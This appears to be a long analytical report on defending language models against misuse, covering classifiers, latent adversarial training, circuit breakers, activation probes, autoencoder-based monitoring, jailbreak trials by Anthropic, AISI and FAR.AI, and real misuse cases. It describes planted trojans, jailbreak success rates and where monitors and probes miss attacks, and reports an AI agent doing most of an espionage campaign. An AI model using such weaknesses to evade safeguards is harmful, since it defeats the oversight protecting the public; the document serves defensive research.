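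Researchers could run a better experiment by training one classifier on weapons and fraud, and another on weapons, fraud and extortion, then sending both undisguised requests for help with extortion. Because the requests would not use jailbreaks, any difference in performance would come from the missing category. The first classifier might still do fairly well, since its underlying model would have learned from ordinary text that extortion is wrong. That would help in practice, but the benefit might not extend to harms that people have not written about. The researchers would also have to decide in advance that extortion was harmful, which nobody has done for an unforeseen category.

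A general-purpose model that judges harm without a fixed list might do better on such a test. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, o3 caught 99% of undisguised harmful requests without special training as a filter, although OpenAI had presumably trained it to recognise many of the same harms. It took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, while LlamaGuard took under 0.05 seconds. At that price, a developer might use it only on conversations that a faster classifier had flagged, as in OpenAI's two-stage monitor, and would again depend on that classifier's list of subjects.

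## Experiments on a model's internal activations

An attacker can word a request for pathogen instructions in many ways. To answer any version, a model has to identify the request, and some of the activations it computes in doing so may be much the same for every wording. A defense that acted on those activations could ignore the wording, so it might stop a jailbreak that nobody had seen before.

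*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) observes that a model can receive vastly more inputs than it uses concepts to process them. Testers who can't find a prompt that triggers a failure may therefore be able to trigger it by changing the activations directly. A developer could then train the failure away without finding the prompt.

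### Training against altered activations

Latent adversarial training takes its name from the latent space, the set of values that a model's activations can take. It adapts the adversarial training that developers use on image classifiers. The developer picks one of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Call everything up to that layer *f* and everything after it *g*, so that *f* turns an input into activations and *g* turns the activations into an output. The two kinds of training differ only in where a simulated attacker makes a change:

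| Method | Objective | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) | ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε |
| Latent adversarial training | min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ) | ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε |

Here *x*ᵢ is a training example, such as a picture, and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer for it. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is, and Σᵢ adds up the losses over all the examples. The attacker's change is δᵢ, its size is ‖δᵢ‖ₚ, and ε is the largest size allowed. The measure of size depends on *p*, and could be the largest change to any one number or the straight-line distance between the old and new values. All the model's adjustable numbers, in both *f* and *g*, are written as θ.

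The formulas are easiest to read from the inside out. For each example, the attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible. The developer then adjusts θ to minimize the total loss under those changes, and the two steps repeat many times. In ordinary adversarial training the attacker alters the picture, while in latent adversarial training the attacker alters the activations partway through the computation.

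A real attacker normally has no access to the activations of a model on a company's servers. Casper and colleagues gave the simulated attacker this access to make up for developers not knowing which inputs a real attacker will use. Some altered activations could not result from any real input, and this wider range of changes may cover attacks that developers failed to find. To keep the changes plausible, the researchers held each altered activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples.

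The limit ε plays a similar role to the variation in Dai and colleagues' bound on unforeseen attacks. Training that succeeded against every change up to ε would protect against any attack that moved the activations by ε or less, whatever the attack looked like. But a developer doesn't know how far a new attack will move them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the change is hard to interpret and that they had no principled way to choose it.

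### Large gains on images, small ones on text

Casper and colleagues first tested the method on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They planted eight trojans, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Four of the triggers were patches added to pictures, and four were natural features that some pictures already contained. The researchers then trained the model on clean pictures with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. Finally, they tested the resulting models on the eight triggers and on 18 attacks from the later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark, none of which had appeared in this training.

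Defenses often make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the researchers plotted that accuracy against accuracy on attacked pictures. They drew a curve through each method's best results and measured the area under it. The increase in area from latent training was 68% larger than the increase from ordinary adversarial training, both for the held-out attacks and for the patch trojans. For trojans with natural triggers, it was only 1.5% larger.

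The gains on text were much smaller. Casper and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa to recognise descriptions of people being injured, then tested it on examples that people had written to fool such a classifier. Latent training beat the ordinary method by 1.1% on those examples and by 1.0% on trojans. One likely reason is that the two methods were already similar. Nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, so the ordinary method altered the list of numbers that the model first assigns to each word. Latent training made its changes only slightly further in, at the third of the model's 24 layers.

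For text generation, Casper and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight trojans, each a keyword that triggered a nonsense reply. They then applied each defense while training only on desirable examples, and measured the probability the model assigned to the undesirable text. Latent training did about as well as ordinary training on the first dataset and better on the second. However, latent training removed the trojans better with the first dataset and ordinary training removed them better with the second, although the trojans were identical. They did not test jailbreaks, so a model that assigned a lower probability to harmful text might still have produced it under attack.

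Some of the training made models more vulnerable. On images, most versions saved during ordinary adversarial training resisted the held-out attacks less well than the model did before that training. In text generation, all three methods sometimes strengthened the trojans, depending on the settings and on when training stopped. Kang and colleagues had also found that more training against one attack could weaken a model against others.

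The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose those that gave good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked data. A developer preparing for an unknown attack has no examples of it to guide that choice, so the method may do somewhat worse in practice than in these tests.

### Training against a specific harm

The attacker in those experiments tries to make the model wrong in any way at all. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. Each of their training examples has a harmful request *x*ᵢ, a refusal *y*ᵢ and a harmful answer *ỹ*ᵢ. In simplified form, the two sides take these steps:

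attacker: choose δᵢ to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *ỹ*ᵢ)

developer: choose θ to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The attacker alters the activations for the request until the model is likely to give the harmful answer, and the developer trains the model to refuse anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues let the attacker alter activations at four layers spread through the model. They also trained the model on harmless conversations to keep it useful.

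They tested Llama-3-8B-instruct on plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack. The average success rate across the six tests was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training, and 1.8% after refusal training combined with attacks on the activations. Refusal training alone raised one attack's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method cut it to 3.3%. With the combined method, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

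These figures probably overstate how often the attacks worked, because the automatic grader sometimes counted a harmless answer as a success. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the deeper layers, because the combined method also altered the numbers assigned to each word, and the Llama 3 comparison did not test that part separately. Sheshadri and colleagues managed to jailbreak the finished model by hand, though they found it fairly hard.

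Targeted training requires examples of harmful answers but not of the prompts attackers might use to get them. It is therefore suited to defending against new attack techniques aimed at a known harm. However, it lacks part of the original method's appeal, because developers cannot write example answers for a harm they have never thought of.

Cunningham and colleagues group latent adversarial training with circuit breakers, also known as short-circuiting, because both methods use a model's internals to retrain it. Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model and compares its activations, *h*, with those of the model in training, *h*′. The training minimises two quantities:

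on harmful text: max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′))

on harmless text: ‖*h* − *h*′‖

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. On harmful text, training therefore pushes the new activations away from the ones that used to produce a harmful answer. On harmless text, it keeps them close to the original. If this works, a model that begins a harmful answer becomes incoherent and produces something useless, whatever the prompt. Adaptive attackers, who study a defense and adjust their attack to it, have defeated some defenses that work on activations. One of the defeated models was Cygnet, from Casper's example, which used circuit breakers.

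Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so an attacker might recover it with a technique the developers did not foresee.

### Probes for known harms

A probe leaves the model unchanged and reads its activations. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the probability that a conversation is harmful is

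*P* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets *w* and *b* from labelled examples. The model has already computed *h*, so the only extra work is one multiplication and one addition for each activation. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, or piece of a word, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

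Cunningham and colleagues wanted to use their probe to stop a harmful answer while the model was still writing it, but their labels applied to whole conversations. A harmful answer can begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight in training to the positions with the highest averages. If *z*ₜ is the averaged score at position *t*, its weight is exp(*z*ₜ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all positions. With averaged scores of −2, −2 and 3, the last position gets 98.7% of the weight, so the harmless opening has almost no effect on training.

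The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations in which red-teamers sought information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This success rate nearly matched that of a classifier that needs much more computation, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The true success rate may be higher, because the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even late in the answer.

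None of those red-teamers had contributed to the training data, so this is a better test than a random split of the same people's work. The result is good evidence about new attempts by new people, but weaker evidence about new techniques, because different people can use the same one. Every conversation also concerned a kind of harm that the probe's training covered.

The probe was most useful alongside a separate classifier. Their outputs differed more than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than either alone. Reading activations therefore seems to be one way to add a second check that makes different mistakes from the first. In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The final decision for that traffic uses a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

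Google DeepMind's researchers tested probes on a wider range of unfamiliar inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate security work. They compared several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that they asked to judge each prompt:

| Test | Simple linear probe | Older attention probe | Selected new probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
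|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
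| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts mainly because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so even high scores on a short harmful passage had little effect. If 100 tokens of an attack scored 10 each and the other 899,900 tokens scored −1 each, the average would be almost exactly −1, and the probe would classify the prompt as harmless. The new probe averages the scores in every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful passage still counts. Kramár and colleagues designed it to handle long prompts without training on any, so its 3.0% is a success against a problem they knew about. Training an older design on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

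The results for published jailbreaks and rewritten attacks are better evidence about new techniques, since the training included neither. The selected probe missed very few of the jailbreaks but missed 42.5% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. An automatic check confirmed that these rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers. Activations clearly helped the probe detect attacks despite some kinds of wording, but not all. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

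Some of the misses are due to the threshold, which the researchers set by counting wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as missing an attack. Another probe in the comparison missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, which would make it useless in practice.

A language model can check the prompts that a probe is unsure about. When Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts with middling probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe and the model together made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. But as in OpenAI's two-stage monitor, an attack that the first stage confidently passes as harmless never reaches the language model.

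Probes are probably the most useful of these methods against new techniques aimed at listed harms. They take little compute, and a successful jailbreak usually requires the model to work with the harmful content, which gives the probe something to detect. Probes lose this advantage when a user splits a harmful task across separate conversations, as Glukhov and colleagues described. Each set of activations then reflects one harmless piece, and the model may never represent the whole task.

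### Harms that nobody has labelled

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it has no label for an unlisted harm. In the earlier example of false clinic bookings, there would be no reason to expect a probe for cyberattacks to react. A probe for something broader, such as an intention to deceive, might catch more. But if an agent books one appointment and has no information about the thousands of others, its activations would not represent any intention to deceive.

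Anomaly detection, which needs no labels for harm, can work on activations as well as on network traffic. The defender measures how far each new conversation's activations depart from those that ordinary conversations produce. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D*(*h*) = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − μ)),

where μ is the average of the ordinary activations and *C* is a table of how they vary together. The raised T and the −1 are standard operations on lists and tables of numbers, and their effect here is to make a departure count for more when it breaks a usual pattern. Take two activations that each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both equal 2, the distance is about 2.1. If one equals 2 and the other −2, the distance is about 8.9, although neither number is unusual by itself.

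Checking a model's activations for unusual patterns could reveal an odd combination of concepts in a request whose words look ordinary. But false alarms would far outnumber real cases of misuse, as they do when a detector looks for unusual messages. The defender would also need a new baseline of normal activations for each model, since retraining changes them. The method is better suited to choosing conversations for closer study than to blocking them.

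Someone then has to work out what the unusual activations mean. *LatentQA* describes a decoder, a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. A decoder can express far more than the single score a probe gives. But training one requires examples in which researchers already know what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this limits how widely such tools can learn.

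Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoid the need for labels by translating in both directions. One copy of the language model, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a text *z*. A second copy, *R*, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. If the text leaves out something important, the second copy can't restore it, so *V* learns to write more informative descriptions. Nothing in the formula forces *V* to write readable text. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries and then penalising *V* for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

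To test whether the descriptions captured anything that influenced the model's output, the researchers studied how Claude Opus 4.6 finished a rhyme. The description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. About half the time, the model then switched to a rhyme that fitted the edit. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, though far from perfectly.

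A reader of such descriptions could, in principle, notice a harm that nobody had listed. In the closest experiment, researchers trained a hidden motive into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators using the tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, even without access to the training data that had caused it. Without the tool, they found it less than 3% of the time. The tool helped considerably, but investigators still failed in most attempts. The experiment also concerned a motive in the model, whereas a user's harmful plan might leave much weaker traces in the activations, or none.

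The descriptions can also be wrong, sometimes including details that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as a made-up quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were false, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An investigator can catch a false quotation by checking the conversation, but a false claim about what the model was inferring is much harder to catch, so it would be unfair to ban a user on that evidence alone.

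Computation also limits the method, because the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take three million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts, so something that needs less computation has to choose which activations to describe. If that is a probe for known harms, the tool may never describe a harm the probe wasn't built to detect.

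*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools for translating activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. Much of this work looks for misbehavior by the model itself. Lindsey's main argument for monitoring activations is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that read only the text less dependable. A model could also recognize that a user intends misuse without writing that down, so the tools may become more useful against misuse as well.

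Developers may think of a harm but dismiss it until a more capable model makes it practical. They can then describe the harm at once, but may have few real examples to train on. Shone and Dunlap built detectors from individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, by choosing those whose behavior matched a description of the target. These detectors needed no labelled examples and generally found harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. A developer could use one as a stopgap while collecting data to train a classifier.

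*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of finding overlooked misuse, though its method doesn't interpret activations. After each of its responses, Claude writes a short assessment of whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the system reuses the computation it has already done for the conversation. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

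On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Both systems are language models that can describe a harm in free text, so neither depends on a fixed set of labels as a probe does. But these percentages measure agreement between the two systems, so a harm that neither detected would not lower the 78% or 94% figures.

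## Red-team trials: defenses tested by attackers who adapt

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the attacks before they saw how the defense responded. A real attacker who fails tries something else. Red-team trials let people do the same, often for prize money, and record how far they get and how long it takes.

### Assuming a capable attacker

These trials use worst-case threat modeling, in which the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works, has ample time, and will change the attack whenever it fails. The first assumption comes from cryptography and is known as Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Secret designs tend to leak, and anyone can learn a good deal about a chatbot's safeguards by using it. But an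 army can replace a lost key at once, and the nearest equivalent for a classifier, which has no key, is retraining.

Worst-case modeling puts limits on the attacker's resources instead of listing attacks. Let *b* be a budget of money, time, skill and access, and let *A*(*b*) be every attack that someone with that budget could devise. If *s*(*a*) is the share of harmful requests on which attack *a* works, the defender wants to know

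the largest value of *s*(*a*) for any *a* in *A*(*b*).

The defender therefore doesn't have to predict the technique. An attacker's budget is easier to estimate, since a lone novice is unlikely to have a research team or a million dollars.

However, testers can try only a small part of *A*(*b*), so the best attack they find shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. If a team finds a jailbreak in seven hours, we know that seven hours of that team's work is enough, but if it finds nothing in 700 hours, another team might still succeed in ten.

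Like the red-team tests described earlier, this approach still needs a list of harms, because somebody has to write the harmful requests used to calculate *s*(*a*). The choice of requests can matter a lot. In Anthropic's first trial, over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

### Two trials of Anthropic's first classifiers

The first trial, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, gave participants some advantages a real attacker would lack. Sharma and colleagues told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. For most of the program, participants could submit their answers, find out which had passed, and try once more.

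Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (margin of error 3,242 to 7,417) over two months and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unprotected model, no report answered more than five, and nobody answered more than six across all their reports. These scores may overstate what the attackers got, because the best reports mostly exploited the scoring rather than defeating the classifiers. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

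One report at first appeared to contain answers to every question, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged each answer. Testing only the classifier would have missed this error. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not count it against the classifier, though an attacker would still have obtained the information.

More seriously, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that refused about 1.74% and stopped more of the attacks recorded in the trial. But the participants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype, so replaying them could not show how the same people would have attacked the new version.

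In February 2025, Anthropic held a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 entrants spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two and shared $55,000. One used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one it considered borderline. The other two needed several different jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by HackerOne, which helped run the challenge.

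The first trial could easily have produced no universal jailbreaks even if its classifiers were no stronger than those in the public challenge. If people find one per 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%. This calculation assumes that success is equally likely in every hour, which is surely wrong, because all four successes came at the end. Perhaps the entrants were learning as they went, or the prizes Anthropic added on the third day made a difference.

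The total of 3,700 hours is also a poor measure of the time one attacker needs. It averages about 11 hours for each of the 339 entrants, and because the challenge lasted only a week, even those who succeeded can have spent only a small part of the total. But 335 entrants failed, and an attacker can't know in advance whether they will succeed.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told entrants quickly whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It would normally investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers against any jailbreak it found.

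### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has had its own experts attack many companies' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares tests of two systems released six months apart. In both, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. On the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The second developer's defenses evidently stopped known attacks but not an unforeseen one.

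AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Progress outside biology was much slower. AISI often found it far easier to break the same model's protection against other harms, and some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them. AISI thinks the main factor is how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

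The most recent jailbreak times are for cyberattacks. In 2026, The Decoder reported that AISI had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before the release of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's safety document by the security company Penligent. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported.

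The seven hours in 2025 and the six hours in 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the tests covered different harms and the testers have been improving too. The two times therefore don't show that defenses have stopped improving. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies describes attacks becoming more sophisticated as defenses get stronger. A system that takes six hours to break today might have taken the same team much longer two years ago.

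### What a jailbreak costs

Hours of expert work are hard to compare across companies when testers use different methods. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, therefore ran the same attacks against four leading models in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

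The test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on a small sample of the requests, then tried only the more successful attacks on the full set. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of the five subjects. This is a looser standard than Anthropic's, which required an answer to every question.

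| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), slightly exaggerates the result for Grok. It describes a $58 attack that worked in every subject, but $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that worked in at least one. The jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one subject. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

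Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, so tailored attacks might work better.

The results also varied by subject, as AISI's did. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier version, Grok 4.3. None of those ten worked on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

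Some developers have yet to deal with attacks that are already public. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request and took them about 15 minutes. DeepSeek could have found this problem by testing the new model with the jailbreak for the old one, and it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

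Some models fail even against known threats, whereas the usual worry is that defenses built on those threats will fail against unknown ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed against a known attack on known harms. In FAR.AI's leaderboard too, most of the components that broke Grok and Gemini came from public sources, and Timm and colleagues say that defenses already used by other companies could stop these components. Covering the known attacks properly would considerably improve these models' defenses.

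### What "none found" is worth

The zeros in the table are good evidence that the two stronger models covered those attacks, but much weaker evidence about other attacks. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations work. As many as 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could therefore still work. A random search would find one slowly, but an attacker who understood the defense might find one in very few attempts.

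FAR.AI also left out every method that adapts an attack to the target's responses. One excluded method, which AISI announced in February 2026, automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such methods are often more complex and expensive, so Timm and colleagues plan to add them later. Their leaderboard therefore measures how well models resist a large, varied set of fixed attacks, but not how well they resist the adaptive attacker that worst-case threat modeling assumes.

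FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.5, although AISI had developed one in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's test, so the two teams may have faced different defenses. But the results would be consistent even if OpenAI had changed nothing, since AISI's experts could study one model and adapt their attacks to it.

A zero is also weaker evidence when the developer has learned from the same testers. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's newer classifiers. Anthropic presumably fixed much of what they found, as it should, but those fixes make the next test by the same people easier to pass. A test by a team Anthropic had never worked with, using techniques Anthropic had never seen, would provide stronger evidence.

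When people checked a sample of the automated grader's decisions, they found that it had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreak attempts and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successes. If those error rates applied equally to every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score about 62%, below the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but argue, reasonably, that the gaps between models are too large for this to change their ranking. The grading errors do make a result of zero somewhat less certain. A jailbreak that worked on half the requests would also count as a failure in this test, yet it might be all that an expert with a few specific questions needed.

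FAR.AI intends to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but its announcement still describes only the July round. More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses attacks collected in public competitions. In November 2026, it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about a 69% chance of at least one success against Gemini and 25% against Astra. These figures measure individual answers rather than universal jailbreaks, so they can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's results, but they show that the newest models still sometimes fail.

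Outsiders may soon have less evidence of this kind. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that AISI would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI was one of the most informative testers because it had broken every system it tested. If its experts can't examine a model, the lack of a reported jailbreak may only mean that fewer capable people have looked for one.

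### Does cost deter attackers?

People often reply that a safeguard needn't be unbreakable, because the effort of breaking it deters most attackers. Someone who gives up after an hour won't break a system that takes an expert seven hours. The Project Zero researchers found that even professional attackers prefer the easiest route, and the novices in Anthropic's threat model have less skill and probably less patience.

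The trials may also understate how hard a real attack would be, because they mostly leave out what happens after a classifier flags a chat. The entrants in Anthropic's public challenge averaged almost 900 chats each. A customer who spent that many chats asking about chemical weapons would risk losing the account long before finding a jailbreak. AISI argues that making attacks harder also has a broader benefit. Strong defenses on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare.

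But only the first attacker has to find a jailbreak. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people then use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. Once someone had written the DeepSeek jailbreak, everyone else could copy it. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects against novices only while the jailbreak stays private, or if the developer can block it soon after it spreads.

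FAR.AI argues that people whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable models. An attacker has little reason to spend $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 will give the same help for $58. The extra expense makes more sense if Fable 5 can do something the others can't, as Anthropic has said of its biological knowledge. The strongest safeguards are therefore most useful on the most advanced models, for as long as they stay ahead.

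Many jailbreaks also used to make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Developers can no longer count on a jailbreak leaving the attacker with a much weaker model.

Neither seven hours nor $14,000 is much to a government, an organised criminal group, or even a determined individual who has spent months planning an attack. The argument that attacks take too much time and money is convincing for the many people who might misuse a model if it were easy. It is much less reassuring about the few who could do the most damage, since they can keep adapting for longer than any of these trials lasted.

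## Deployed systems: misuse reports and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Red-teamers usually work from a list of harms written by someone else, while people who misuse a released system choose their own aims. Developers' threat reports, which describe misuse the developers have found and stopped, are therefore the best place to look for kinds of misuse that safeguards did not cover. Released systems also provide evidence of what happens when someone gets past a safeguard in public. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew three days after its release in June 2026.

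### Three kinds of misuse first seen in use

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much money to ask for. After discovering the operation, Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for this kind of activity and added a new detection method.

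The next month, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be espionage. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to target about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of decisions.

The third case is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, in some cases with help from other companies.

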